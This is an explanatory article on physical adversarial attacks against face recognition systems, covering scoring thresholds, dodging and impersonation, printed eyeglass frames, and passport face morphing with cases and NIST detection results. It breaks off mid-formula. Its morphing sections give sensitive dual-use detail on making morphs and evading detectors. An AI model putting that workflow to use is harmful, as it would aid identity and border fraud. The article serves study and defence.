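# Physical adversarial attacks on face recognition systems

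## How a face recognition system decides, and what attackers want from it

Face recognition systems automatically compare images of faces, either to confirm that people are who they claim to be or to find out who they are. Phones use face recognition to unlock, banks to open accounts remotely, airports to check travellers against their documents, and police forces to search collections of photographs. A physical adversarial attack is an attempt to change the result by changing what is in front of the camera. The attacker wears or applies something, such as printed eyeglass frames, a sticker, makeup or a mask, with a pattern that a computer has calculated for the purpose. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 papers on the subject from 2016 to 2024. It distinguishes physical attacks, which alter only the scene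 in front of the camera, from digital attacks, which alter the image's pixels after the camera has captured them.

### From photograph to score

When a customer opens a bank account on her phone, she may photograph her identity card and then her own face, and the bank's software has to decide whether both pictures show the same person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs large public tests of this technology. In *Face Recognition*, a talk for NIST, Grother (2026) divided the work into capture, detection and alignment, extraction of a feature vector, and comparison.

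In the detection step, a neural network scans the picture and puts a box around the face. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) names MTCNN and RetinaFace as leading detectors. In the alignment step, software locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose, mouth and jaw, then rotates, scales and shifts the picture until the eyes sit at fixed positions in a standard crop. Kilany and Mahfouz report that alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, a recognition network published in 2015, from 98.87% to 99.63%, which removes about two thirds of the errors.

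The aligned crop goes to the matcher, a neural network that turns each face image into a list of numbers, called an embedding or template, and compares it with others. Developers train the matcher on large collections of labelled photographs, adjusting its weights until embeddings of the same person lie close together and embeddings of different people lie far apart. Templates have no standard format. Among the commercial algorithms that Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka tested in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (2019), they ranged from under 100 bytes to more than four kilobytes.

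The customer's own picture yields one embedding, a, and the portrait on her card another, b. A common way to compare them is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two lists when one treats them as arrows in a space of many dimensions:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of the arrow, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Arrows that point the same way score 1 and arrows at right angles score 0. Recent matchers scale every embedding to length 1 (Kim, Paik and colleagues, *Breaking High Confidence*, 2026), so the denominator is 1 and only direction affects the score.

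The last element is the threshold, the score above which the system counts two images as the same person. The system's owner sets it, and Grother treats it as a policy tool. A raw score means little without it. In an example from his talk, two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, scored 6803.72 on a 2024 algorithm from Idemia and 0.4118 on a 2025 algorithm from Paravision, and both were strong matches. A 2014 algorithm from NEC missed the match, though its score of 0.562 was higher than Paravision's. Such scores can be compared by how often two different people would reach them, which is in fewer than 5 comparisons in 10 million for the Idemia and Paravision scores and 2 in 1,000 for the NEC score.

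### Two errors and one threshold

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between images of the same person that it wrongly rejects. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error, because the scores overlap. Ageing, blur and bad light lower the scores of genuine pairs, while twins, siblings and lookalikes raise the scores of pairs that should fail. If the bank raises its threshold, it admits fewer impostors but turns away more of its own customers.

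Owners therefore tend to choose an acceptable false match rate first and derive the threshold from it. Kim and colleagues treat a rate of one in a million, at which NIST reports its one-to-one results, as high-security. They point out that most earlier attack studies used a rate of around one in a thousand. Apple claims about one in a million for Face ID, its phone unlocking system.

These rates are averages, and they vary with the people and images being compared. For one algorithm, at a threshold with a nominal false match rate of 3 in 100,000, Grother found rates as high as about 1 in 1,550 among men aged 20 to 35 for some pairings of countries of birth. Poor image quality can sharply raise the other error rate, the share of enrolled people the system fails to recognise. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) applied a threshold of 0.495, calibrated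 on images of the original quality, to degraded ones. In one badly degraded condition, the system recognised only 0.6% to 1.7% of the enrolled people, even though none of them was trying to evade it.

Attackers either try to avoid being recognized as themselves, which is called dodging, or try to pass for one particular other person, which is called impersonation. The terms vary. In *Adversarial Generative Nets*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018) equate dodging with an untargeted attack and impersonation with a targeted one. Kilany and Mahfouz call dodging obfuscation, and Grother calls the two attacks evasion and spoofing. But the distinction is the same, and *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) still divides the field by it.

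Whether an attack succeeds depends on the threshold as well as the score. In an illustrative case with invented numbers, a man's face scores 0.70 against his own enrolled photograph, and a patterned pair of glasses lowers the score to 0.45. He dodges recognition if the threshold is 0.50, but not if it is 0.40. The effect reverses for an impersonator, whose score of 0.45 against somebody else's photograph would be accepted at 0.40 and rejected at 0.50. Raising the threshold to keep impostors out therefore makes dodging easier.

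### One claimed identity or a whole gallery

In verification, the software makes one comparison to check whether someone, such as a bank's customer, is the particular person they claim to be. Identification is a search, in which the system compares one face with everybody in a gallery or watchlist.

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka distinguish three uses of such a search. At a gym or on a cruise ship, people who walk up to the camera imply that they are enrolled, and the right answer is usually one name. At a watchlist camera, or in a check for duplicate driving licence applications, people imply that they are *not* enrolled, and the right answer is usually an empty list. In a criminal investigation, nobody makes either claim. Operators set the threshold to zero, and the software returns a ranked list of candidates for a human examiner.

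Searching a large gallery multiplies the chances of a false match. The counterpart of the false match rate here is the false positive identification rate, which *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) defines as the probability that the system takes an unauthorised person for one of those enrolled. If a search consists of N separate comparisons, each with false match rate f, then the chance that none of them goes wrong is (1 − f)^N, and the chance of at least one false match is

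1 − (1 − f)^N

which comes to roughly N × f as long as that product is small. For illustration, let f be one in a million and let the gallery hold 10,000 people. The formula gives 0.00995, about 1%. So a stranger who does nothing at all has one chance in a hundred of setting off an alarm. With a weaker matcher the figures deteriorate quickly. Daugman, in *Statistical Demands of Identification versus Verification*, starts from one false match per thousand comparisons and arrives at an 18% chance of error in a database of 200 people and 86% in a database of 2,000.

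The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent and that the algorithm searches by comparing the face with each gallery entry in turn. According to NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, most algorithms do search this way, but a significant minority do not, and some of those keep the false positive rate steady however large the gallery grows. For algorithms that compare entry by entry, *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) summarises evidence that scores against the wrong people shift upwards as galleries grow, while scores against the right person stay largely the same.

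Staffing also affects where the threshold is set. Grother and colleagues imagine a passport office with 10,000 applications a day and enough reviewers to examine ten cases an hour. It would set its threshold so that about 2.4% of searches raise a false alarm, or 240 a day. A watchlist camera in a busy station, with far more faces and fewer reviewers, needs a higher threshold, which makes dodging easier.

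Systems also differ in whether "unknown" is a possible answer. A closed-set system always names one of its enrolled people, even if the person on camera is a stranger. An open-set system can return no match when no score clears the threshold. Grother and colleagues observe that real applications are almost always open-set. A cruise ship with every passenger enrolled is a rare exception. Laboratory targets have often been closed-set. Tong, Chen and colleagues describe these as classifiers that choose among the identities in their training data in *FaceSec*, a framework for testing robustness from the years of the COVID-19 pandemic. A dodger evades a closed-set system when any other name scores highest, but to evade an open-set system, the dodger's own score must fall below a fixed threshold.

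### The four cases

Crossing the attacker's two aims with the system's two tasks gives four cases.

| Attack | Score that must move | Direction, and past what | Who would want it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodging against verification | The attacker's face against the attacker's own reference photograph | Down, below the threshold | Someone confronted with an old photograph who denies being the person in it |
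| Impersonation against verification | The attacker's face against the victim's reference photograph | Up, above the threshold | A phone thief, a fraudster applying for credit, a traveller with a borrowed passport |
| Dodging against identification | The attacker's face against every enrolled photograph of the attacker | Down, below the threshold; in a closed-set system, below the best score of somebody else | A person on a watchlist, an applicant for a second licence, a passer-by who objects to the search |
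| Impersonation against identification | The attacker's face against the target's enrolled photograph | Up, above the threshold and above the score of everybody else enrolled | An intruder at a staff entrance, or someone who wants another person's name in the log |

In most settings, dodging a verification system only locks the attacker out. Researchers still measure it because public test sets come as pairs of photographs, and one pair is enough for a test. The results serve as an imperfect stand-in for dodging a watchlist. A police gallery may hold many pictures of one person; the mugshot collection in the 2019 NIST tests contained 26.1 million images of about 12 million people. The attacker has to score below the threshold against every picture of himself. He also has to stay below it against pictures of everyone else, because a match to the wrong person would still raise an alarm and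 bring an officer to him.

When investigators work without a threshold, lowering a match score by a fixed amount does not guarantee that a dodger will evade identification. His photograph must rank low enough that the examiner stops reading before reaching it, so how far it must fall depends on the length of the list.

### How a pattern moves a score

Patterns can shift scores because neural networks have a weakness that researchers first documented in ordinary image classifiers. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that an alteration too slight for a person to notice could change a network's answer if someone computed it rather than choosing it at random. The paper called such inputs adversarial examples. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates the idea with a picture of a panda that looks the same to a human after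 the alteration but that the network now labels incorrectly. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes this weakness to the largely linear way in which networks add up their inputs. A small change to one pixel has almost no effect, but small changes to many thousands of pixels, each in the direction that helps the attacker, add up to a large change in the output.

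An attacker who has the matcher's weights can use calculus to work out whether lightening each pixel would raise or lower the score. They can then change the pixels slightly to move the score in the direction they want, and repeat the process.

A physical attacker cannot repaint every pixel of the picture, the wall behind included. He works on a bounded area and changes it a great deal. Wang and colleagues write the resulting image as

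(1 − M) · x + M · p

where x is the ordinary photograph, p the pattern, and M a mask with the value 1 wherever the glasses or sticker cover the face and 0 everywhere else. A bounded pattern of this kind is a patch. In the tests by Tong and colleagues, the digital attack could change any pixel in the photograph by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255, whereas patches could use the full range inside their area, over 200 rounds of adjustment. To dodge an open-set system, the attacker chooses the pattern that makes one minus the cosine similarity to his own reference photograph as large as possible; to impersonate, he makes the same quantity as small as possible for the victim's photograph. (Attacks meant for printing add terms that keep the colours printable and the pattern smooth.)

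All this assumes access to the matcher. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target matcher's structure and weights. This assumption favors the attacker, and NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, justifies studying it as a worst-case test. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that access and may only be able to submit images and read the results. NIST classifies attacks with partial knowledge as gray-box. A black-box attacker can submit many images and infer from the results which changes help. He can also build or download a surrogate model, attack that, and hope for transfer, meaning that a pattern computed on one model also works against another. The 2013 paper found that adversarial examples made for one network often fooled others with different layers or different training data.

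Tong and colleagues tested how well attacks work when the attacker doesn't know the target model. They added eyeglass frames to 100 test photographs digitally, without printing any, and attacked five closed-set systems. Dodging succeeded on 98% to 100% of the photographs when the attacker had full knowledge of the target, but on only 3% to 23% with no knowledge. Knowing only the training data barely helped, while knowing only the network's architecture raised the success rate to between 26% and 90%. On another 100 photographs, frames computed without any knowledge of the target dodged two open-set matchers 79% and 54% of the time, with the threshold set for one false match in a thousand. Tong and colleagues conclude that open-set systems are more vulnerable, but the photographs and training also differed, so the size of the gap should be treated with some caution. Those matchers are now old,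 and newer attacks exist. *Adversarial Camouflage* describes a later design, a textured mesh for 3D printing, as transferring better to unseen models.

A universal pattern is meant to work for many wearers, so that they don't each have to compute their own. Wang and colleagues describe such patterns as hard to optimise and less successful, and results from simulated eyeglass frames support this. When 20 photographs had to share one eyeglass pattern, the success rate of white-box dodging fell from 98–100% to between 2% and 62%, depending on the matcher. Patterned face masks, which cover far more skin, did better, at 56% to 91%.

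The figures above are attack success rates, meaning the share of attempts or video frames in which the attacker achieves their aim. The rate depends on the threshold, as with the glasses at 0.45, and on how successes are counted. Tong and colleagues define it as one minus the system's accuracy, so a photograph that the system would have got wrong without any attack counts as a success for the attacker.

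### Why impersonation is usually harder

Kilany and Mahfouz call targeted attacks more complicated than untargeted ones, and the geometry of embeddings may explain why. The illustrative man's genuine score of 0.70 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees between his two embeddings, and a threshold of 0.50 corresponds to 60 degrees. To dodge, he needs to turn his embedding another 14 degrees away from the reference, and in a space of many dimensions, many directions lead away from it. Embeddings of unrelated people often lie at roughly right angles, so an impersonator has to turn his embedding by about 30 degrees, specifically towards the target's embedding.

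The threshold can reverse this. At a lax setting of 0.20, or 78 degrees, the impersonator in the same example has to move only 12 degrees, while the dodger has to move 33. The impersonator also has less distance to cover if the target resembles them. Everyday camera problems mostly help the dodger, because blur and shadow lower genuine scores, but Grother showed an image of 32 by 24 pixels producing a high score between two different people.

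Repeated attempts help the impersonator and hurt the dodger. An impersonator trying to unlock a phone needs to succeed only once. Suppose each try has a 10% chance of success; five independent tries then give a 41% chance. A dodger walking past a surveillance camera has to succeed every time the system compares his face. A pattern that works in 90% of frames would survive 30 independent frames only 4% of the time, though the true figure would be higher because neighbouring frames resemble each other. A lockout after five failures therefore considerably limits the impersonator but doesn't affect the dodger, who has no control over how often the camera looks.

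Limits on attempts also make an attack harder to prepare. Many of the earlier methods that Kim and colleagues review, which are guided by the similarity scores a service returns, needed between 4,000 and 300,000 queries. One that used only 100 passed a one-in-a-million threshold for only about 0.2% of the faces they tried from LFW, a public benchmark of 13,233 photographs. Their own refinement, also using 100 queries, raised success to between 33% and 89% on a range of open-source matchers. It submits reconstructed face images, so the result does not directly apply to anything a person could wear, but it does mean that a strict threshold combined with a modest query limit is no longer a sufficient defense.

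Some intruders only need the system to mistake them for any one of its enrolled users. *Accuracy Limits as a Barrier to Biometric System Security* (2024) derives from the false match rate how many trials such an intruder needs, and how many users a system can enrol before its security drops below a given level. In the illustrative gallery of 10,000, where each new face has a 1% chance of a false match, an intruder would need to try about 100 different faces on average, without adding a computed pattern to any of them.

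## Disguises and morphed passport photographs, from 2010

Attackers can also work without a computed pattern, by disguising themselves or by tampering with the photograph that the system compares them with. Disguises came first, in 2010, when the artist Adam Harvey began CV Dazzle, a series of face-paint and hair designs meant to stop software from finding a face. He studied how the Viola–Jones detector, then the dominant one, searches an image for typical arrangements of light and dark areas, and designed against it by hand. Yamada and colleagues built glasses that emit near-infrared light, which people cannot see but camera sensors record as noise. Feng and Prabhakaran targeted recognition instead of detection. Their system for makeup artists divides a face into seven parts and picks out those that differ most from the population average, on the theory that these make a person identifiable.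 The artist then covers, paints or reshapes them.

*Accessorize to a Crime*, by Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, reviewed all three efforts in 2016. Harvey's designs attract attention, and someone wearing infrared lamps would struggle to deny doing so deliberately. Feng and Prabhakaran tested their designs on matchers such as Eigenfaces and Fisherfaces, which date from the 1990s and were no longer state of the art. None of the three lets the wearer impersonate a chosen person. Neural networks have since displaced Viola–Jones, so designs that exploit its weaknesses now have few systems to work against.

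### The magic passport

Morphing changes the reference photograph instead of the traveller's face. *The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014) introduced the attack with a story about a wanted man who cannot use his own passport and asks a friend for help. The friend, who has no criminal record, applies for a new passport in his own name and submits a morph, an image that blends both men's faces. If the official notices nothing odd, the passport office issues a document that either man can use.

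A passport issued with a morphed photograph is a genuine document, so it passes every optical and electronic integrity check at the border. The deception happens earlier, at the passport application counter. An ordinary impersonator has to make his face resemble a reference photograph he can't change, but the two people whose faces are combined in a morph choose the reference photograph themselves.

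They can do so because many countries let applicants supply their own picture. In *Updates on Face Morphing*, Ngan (2024) described the American procedure as of November 2024. Applicants mailed in a two-inch-square print, and the passport office scanned it and had a person examine it.

The morph must look like the accomplice to a person at the passport office and match the wanted man at the border, often in an automated gate. The conspirators therefore have a reason to use more of the accomplice's face than the wanted man's. *Morph Creation and Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems to Morphing* (Ferrara and Franco, 2022) shows an uneven blend that is almost indistinguishable from the accomplice but contains enough of the wanted man to fool commercial matchers.

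### How morphs are made

In the traditional method, software or a patient person marks matching landmarks on both portraits, such as the corners of the eyes and the outline of the lips. After lining up the eyes, the program computes an in-between position for each landmark. If u is a landmark in the first portrait and v its counterpart in the second, the new position is

r = (1 − α) · u + α · v

where α, a number between 0 and 1, is the second person's share. The program joins the landmarks into a mesh of triangles and stretches or squeezes each triangle until its corners sit on the new positions. This step, warping, gives both faces the same shape. Blending then averages the two warped portraits, A and B, at every pixel position p:

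I(p) = (1 − α) · A(p) + α · B(p)

With α at 0.3, the morph takes 30% from the second person. The shares for shape and texture can differ. Ferrara and Franco report that texture affects both people and matchers more than shape does, and that setting the two shares separately significantly raises the chance of success, especially for lookalikes.

A raw morph usually has flaws. Automatic landmarks cover the face but not the hair or ears, so those regions are poorly aligned and show ghostly double outlines. The usual remedy is to adjust the skin colour and replace the area around the face with the same area from one of the original portraits. Smaller faults, such as double edges around the nostrils or two sets of reflections in the iris, need skilled retouching by hand, and in 2022 Ferrara and Franco knew of no effective automatic fix. Printing the picture at passport size and scanning it hides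 many of the remaining flaws. In countries that accept paper photographs, the passport office does the scanning itself.

Generative models can produce morphs without using landmarks. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which produces images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real photographs. Training the two against each other makes the images more realistic. To produce a morph, the attacker finds the internal code from which the generator would reproduce each portrait, averages the two codes and generates a face from the average. The first such system, MorGAN, produced images of only 64 by 64 pixels, while passport standards require at least 90 pixels between the eyes. Later work with a larger generator, StyleGAN, produced images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. MIPGAN, which followed, added a final optimisation step that makes the generated face more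 like both contributors, because a realistic face is useless to them if it resembles neither.

Morphs made with diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step, came next. Kiran Raja of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology told a European Association for Biometrics workshop in May 2026 that these morphs lack the telltale flaws of earlier methods and are the hardest to detect, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*.

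### Why one picture can match two people

The geometry of embeddings explains why this works so well. Let a and b be the embeddings of two unrelated people, each scaled to length 1 and at right angles to one another, so that their cosine similarity is 0. The point halfway between them, (a + b)/2, has length 1/√2. Scaling it back to length 1 gives

m = (a + b) / √2

and its similarity to the first person is

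cos(m, a) = (a·a + a·b) / √2 = (1 + 0) / √2 ≈ 0.707

An image with embedding m would lie 45 degrees from both people's embeddings and score 0.707 against each, well above thresholds such as 0.40 or 0.50. If the two people resemble each other, with a similarity of c between their embeddings, the score rises to √((1 + c)/2), which is 0.775 for c = 0.2.

Resemblance matters even more for uneven blends. If embeddings a and b are at right angles, a mixture of 70% a and 30% b, rescaled to length 1, scores 0.92 against a but only 0.39 against b. If a and b instead have a similarity of 0.2, the scores are 0.93 and 0.54, and the second now clears a threshold of 0.50. Biometric Update's *EAB examines biometric enrollment integrity protections against face morphing* reported that Uwe Seidel of Germany's federal criminal police said adding 30% of another person's features can be enough for a match. However,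 a 30% share of a picture isn't the same as a 30% share of an embedding.

A blended photograph only approximates m because the matcher is nonlinear. Averaging the pixels of two portraits and then computing an embedding gives a different result from averaging the two portraits' embeddings. Warping also changes the proportions of both faces, and ghost edges add features that neither person has. GAN morphs average the image generator's codes instead of pixels, but these codes are different from the matcher's embeddings.

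The live photograph also lowers the attacker's match score. Suppose a traveller's new picture scores 0.70 against his old one, and the difference between the two is unrelated to the other contributor. His expected score against a perfect midpoint is then 0.70 × 0.707, or 0.49, just short of 0.50. With a better picture that scores 0.85 against the old one, it rises to 0.60. Published tests therefore need fresh photographs of the contributors, and Patrick Grother confirmed in NIST's *Q and A Log Day3* (2022) that NIST uses them.

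This may also be why accurate matchers do badly. A good matcher gives two pictures of the same person a high score despite changes in light and age, which brings the traveller's score closer to the full 0.707. Raising the threshold above 0.707 would stop the ideal morph, but it would also turn away more honest travellers.

### How often matchers and people accept morphs

NIST counts a morph as successful only if both contributors match it, with each matcher's threshold set at one false match in 10,000. According to Ngan, by November 2024 every modern algorithm that NIST had tested was vulnerable, and so were the operational matchers that parts of the US government had tried. At a workshop in May 2026 she presented results for leading developers, including Idemia, Cognitec and Neurotechnology. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reported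 that the matchers' ordinary miss rates had fallen markedly over seven years, but their resistance to morphs had improved little if at all. Annalisa Franco, who co-wrote *The Magic Passport*, was slightly more hopeful at the same workshop. In her early results, matchers were getting better at resisting morphs, but the morphs were improving too.

Franco used Morphing Attack Potential, a measure from ISO/IEC 20059, the 2025 international standard for testing how well biometric systems resist morphing. The measure is a table. One axis is the number of live photographs that must match the morph, the other is the number of matchers that must accept them, and each cell gives the share of morphs that succeed at that level. A morph that works with many photographs on many matchers is the most dangerous, because a traveller rarely knows which matcher the gate uses.

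Wizwand's leaderboard *Face Morphing Attack on FEI Morph v2 (test)* lists success rates for Arc2Morph, a method from February 2026. With one live photograph, 99.9% of its morphs succeeded on at least one matcher and 98.7% on three. For seven other methods, the rate on three matchers was between 70.2% and 95.9%. The leaderboard doesn't give the number of morphs or the thresholds, so the ranking is more informative than the percentages.

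Human examiners also do poorly. In a 2016 follow-up to *The Magic Passport*, the same Bologna researchers asked 44 border guards and 543 members of the public to compare 80 morphs with photographs of the people whose faces they combined. The guards accepted 74.9% of the morph comparisons and the public 57.6%. Guards also accepted slightly more genuine pairs, 91.7% against 87.8%, but that difference hardly explains the much larger gap on morphs.

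A later experiment used 400 morphs made from 48 people and, for comparison, live pictures from automated border gates. According to the University of Reading's *Man vs Machine*, border guards judged 64.7% of cases correctly and face comparison specialists 72.6%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was lower when participants saw only the suspect photograph. Senior document examiners did about 8 percentage points better than junior ones.

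Instruction seems to help only a little. Technology Networks' *Two fraudsters one passport* describes a 2019 study in which participants detected 49% of morphs at first and 64% after learning about the technique. In another of the study's experiments, detection was still near chance after training. David Robertson of the University of Strathclyde told the 2026 workshop that untrained observers accepted just over two thirds of morphs that blended two faces equally, and improved by only 10 percent once they knew what a morph was. He would rather select staff with a natural talent for comparing unfamiliar faces.

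All these experiments probably overstate how well examiners detect morphs. Morphs made up a large share of the images shown, while an officer at a real counter may go for years without seeing one. Una Kelly, a participant at NIST's 2022 conference, suggested that people would do worse if they knew that only a tiny fraction of the images were morphs.

### Detecting morphs by software

There are two kinds of automatic morph detector. A single-image detector examines only the suspect photograph for traces such as unnatural skin texture, which suits a passport office handling a first application. A differential detector compares the suspect photograph with a trusted picture, usually one taken live at the border, to check whether the two are consistent with a single person. Some differential methods try to undo the blend, a process called "demorphing". Removing the traveller's live face from a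 morph that is half traveller and half accomplice should leave something like the accomplice's face. NIST now tests demorphing separately.

Early detectors were of little practical use. In 2019, NIST set every algorithm to flag one genuine photograph in 100 by mistake and found that more than 88% of morphs went undetected. The exception was a University of Bologna detector tested on morphs made with the university's own technique. Dependence on familiar morphing techniques still limits single-image detection. In August 2025, NIST reported that, at the same false detection rate of 1%, the best single-image detectors caught up to 100% of morphs from generators they had trained on, but well below 40% from unfamiliar ones. An attacker with a new or unusual generator therefore has a large advantage.

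Differential detectors are more consistent, because most build on face recognition technology and compare identities instead of looking for traces of one program. In the best cases, they detected 72% to 90% of morphs across a range of morphing software. Ngan's figures for single leading algorithms, again at a 1% false detection rate, were 64% in November 2024 and about 72% in May 2026. The difference between these two figures doesn't reliably measure progress, because NIST keeps adding new morphs to its tests, including recent diffusion-based ones.

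NIST's *FATE MORPH*, the results page of the continuing evaluation, uses a stricter setting of three false detections per thousand genuine photographs for its summary table. The last update, in January 2026, added an algorithm from the German company secunet. The page uses the ISO/IEC 20059 terms "morphing attack classification error rate" for the share of morphs missed and "bona fide sample classification error rate" for the share of genuine photographs wrongly flagged.

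Whether 72% is good enough depends mostly on how rare morphs are. Suppose 10,000 travellers a day pass through an airport's gates and one of them carries a morph. A detector with a 1% false detection rate would flag about 100 honest travellers a day and catch the impostor on roughly three days in four, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. Even a 0.3% rate would send 30 honest travellers a day for questioning. Ngan therefore recommends that agencies start by running differential detectors in the background and investigate the flagged cases afterwards.

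Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, wrote NIST's guidance for agencies that want to use morph detection. They advise each agency to set the detector's threshold based on its own risk and the number of cases its staff can review. A gate that adds morph detection will reject more honest travellers, and they suggest that the operator might compensate by making the matcher slightly less strict. A looser matcher admits more impostors and accepts weaker morphs, so the operator would rely on the detector to catch morphs that the matcher used to stop.

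When a differential detector flags a traveller, Ngan and Grother recommend a second inspection with a new, high-quality portrait. Officers can then compare the passport photograph, the gate photograph and the new portrait. For an honest traveller, the new portrait should match the passport better than the hurried gate photograph did, and the two pictures taken that day should match each other best. A morphed passport photograph limits how well even a good portrait can match it. The officer therefore has grounds for suspicion if the passport is recent and its match score with the new portrait is still far below what two pictures of one person usually reach. The test is weaker for an old passport, because ageing also lowers the score.

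Passport offices can use their existing search systems in a similar way. When someone applies to renew a passport, a genuine new photograph should bring up the applicant's earlier ones with very high scores. A morph tends to bring up one or both contributors with high but noticeably lower scores. Ngan and Grother suggest combining this search with both kinds of detector and a direct comparison with the applicant's old photographs, and calling the applicant in if all of them indicate a morph.

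Detectors can fail on more than images from unfamiliar generators. Fitzsimmons and Czajka showed in *Ghost Attack* (2026) that an optical overlay, which reflects a second face into the camera's view, also gets past them.

### Documented cases

The earliest reported case predates *The Magic Passport*. *Facial morphing* (2019), a white paper, describes a conventional forgery that German federal police found in 2013, a British passport with a morphed photograph laid over the original under a new film. *Morphing Attack Detection* (Busch, 2023) describes how German activists obtained an authentic passport in September 2018 by applying with a photograph that blended one of their members with Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief.

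In the best-documented criminal scheme, a group sold Albanian citizens a way to travel to Canada through Vienna and Warsaw on genuine Slovenian passports. Customers paid between 15,000 and 30,000 euros, according to Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics but measures are improving*. Several had already passed through automated gates when a Polish border guard caught one. In September 2021 Slovenian police reported that they had detected more than 40 morphing cases at Ljubljana airport within 12 months.

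Matjaž Torkar of Slovenia's interior ministry explained at NIST's 2022 conference that, for each customer, the group looked for a Slovenian citizen who resembled them. The geometry above shows how this helped the group. The passports also held fingerprints. In two that the police obtained, the prints on the chip matched the Slovenian owner's, which helped to prosecute him. Comparing the prints on the chip with the traveller's at the border would have exposed the fraud.

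Morphed photographs may also arrive through remote applications. In *Operational Experiences with Biometric Attack Detection*, Jason Prince of Australia's Department of Home Affairs described pictures submitted through the department's mobile app for travel authorisations. The middle of each traveller's face appeared to have been merged into the head of the same man in a yellow shirt. The department suspected morphing with generative AI but could not confirm it. It mostly suspected travel and immigration agents, who profit from arranging visas, of breaking the app's rule that photographs be taken live.

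Nobody knows how common morphs are, because successful ones go undetected. Science Norway reports that European border inspectors have discovered more than 1,000 morphed passports. According to Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing*, the EU research project iMARS surveyed 20 agencies from 19 countries and found that around half had never detected a morph. The rest had found between one and five, mostly by eye. In a later survey at a NIST conference, 10 of 112 respondents reported more than 200 incidents each in 2024, and another 6 reported at least 50, though some may have counted the same cases. Agencies that look harder also find more, so these figures are a poor measure of how many morphs were missed.

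### Taking the photograph at the office

The most effective countermeasure is to stop accepting photographs from applicants. In live enrolment, the issuing office photographs the applicant in person. Norway and Sweden already did this by 2022, according to *Face Image Morphing* (Busch, 2022). Finland was then preparing to have photo studios sign their pictures digitally and send them straight to the passport office, so that the applicant never handles the file.

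Germany changed its rules for passport photographs in May 2025. Municipal offices now have capture devices that check for a live person. The state-owned printer Bundesdruckerei has installed its model at around 5,500 locations. It records a one-second video of up to 30 images and keeps the best one. Other suppliers serve hundreds more municipalities, and certified photographers can still deliver pictures through the cloud.

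The change is not yet complete in practice. In August 2025 the offices captured only about half of the photographs on site. The other half arrived from a digital camera, through the cloud or as a scan, and a scan brings back the step that hides a morph's flaws. At an unattended booth, an applicant could hold up a morph on a tablet. Ngan and Grother trust such booths only if the booths include an adequate check for a live face and protect the picture from tampering on its way to the agency.

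National reform also does not change how foreign passports are issued. A German border guard still has to accept documents from countries where applicants bring their own pictures, and Ngan argues that live enrolment would be fully effective only if every country adopted it.

Passports already issued are the other gap. Many countries make them valid for ten years, so a morph in one issued in April 2025, just before the German change, can keep working until April 2035. It also becomes harder to catch with time. Frøy Løvåsdal of Norway's National Police Directorate has warned that as a passport approaches its tenth year, ageing makes it much more difficult for both people and algorithms to compare the photo with the holder.

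## Printed eyeglass frames, from 2016

Morphing depends on choosing the reference photograph, but most attackers can only change how they look to the camera. In 2016 Sharif and colleagues did this with eyeglass frames printed in a computed pattern. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026), a survey of ways to conceal identity in images, treats that work as the foundation of physical attacks on face recognition.

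Sharif and colleagues chose glasses because people wear them anyway. If a camera fails to recognise someone wearing glasses, that person can plausibly blame chance, which is harder for someone wearing face paint. The same paper includes digital attacks on the commercial service Face++ and on a face detector, but the attackers had full access to the network in all the tests with worn frames.

### Why faint changes fail in print

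The team began with a digital attack on a 39-layer network that Parkhi and colleagues had trained to recognise 2,622 celebrities. They picked 20 of the celebrities at random, used three photographs of each, and let the attack alter any pixel on the face. Every attempt at dodging and impersonation succeeded. The changes were probably invisible, averaging 1.7 per pixel on a scale of 0 to 255, with a standard deviation of 0.93.

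Printing a pattern and scanning it back in changed each pixel by 22.9 on average, with a standard deviation of 38.22. That error is more than 13 times the size of the changes the attack relied on, so a printed copy would almost certainly lose them. It would also be impossible to apply such a faint, unstructured pattern to skin precisely enough.

Glasses allow large changes in a small area. The frames cover about 6.5% of the networks' 224-by-224-pixel input images, or some 3,260 pixels, and their pattern can use colours strong enough to survive printing errors. In digital tests against three networks, with 10 or 20 people per network and three photographs of each person, altering only the frames was enough for dodging in every attempt. Impersonation succeeded every time against the two smaller networks, and in 91.67% of attempts against the network with 2,622 identities. The team attributes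 the failures to the size of that set, in which other people's identities lie between some attackers and their targets.

### Building the objective

The program starts with frames in a solid colour, such as yellow, and adjusts the colours over up to 300 rounds. In each round it calculates which small changes would improve a single number, called the objective. Each term in the objective addresses one way the attack could fail.

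The classification loss measures whether the attack fools the network. The network computes a score s for each of its N enrolled people and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For an image x, the loss for person c is the negative logarithm of that person's probability:

L(x, c) = −log( exp(s_c) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s_N)) )

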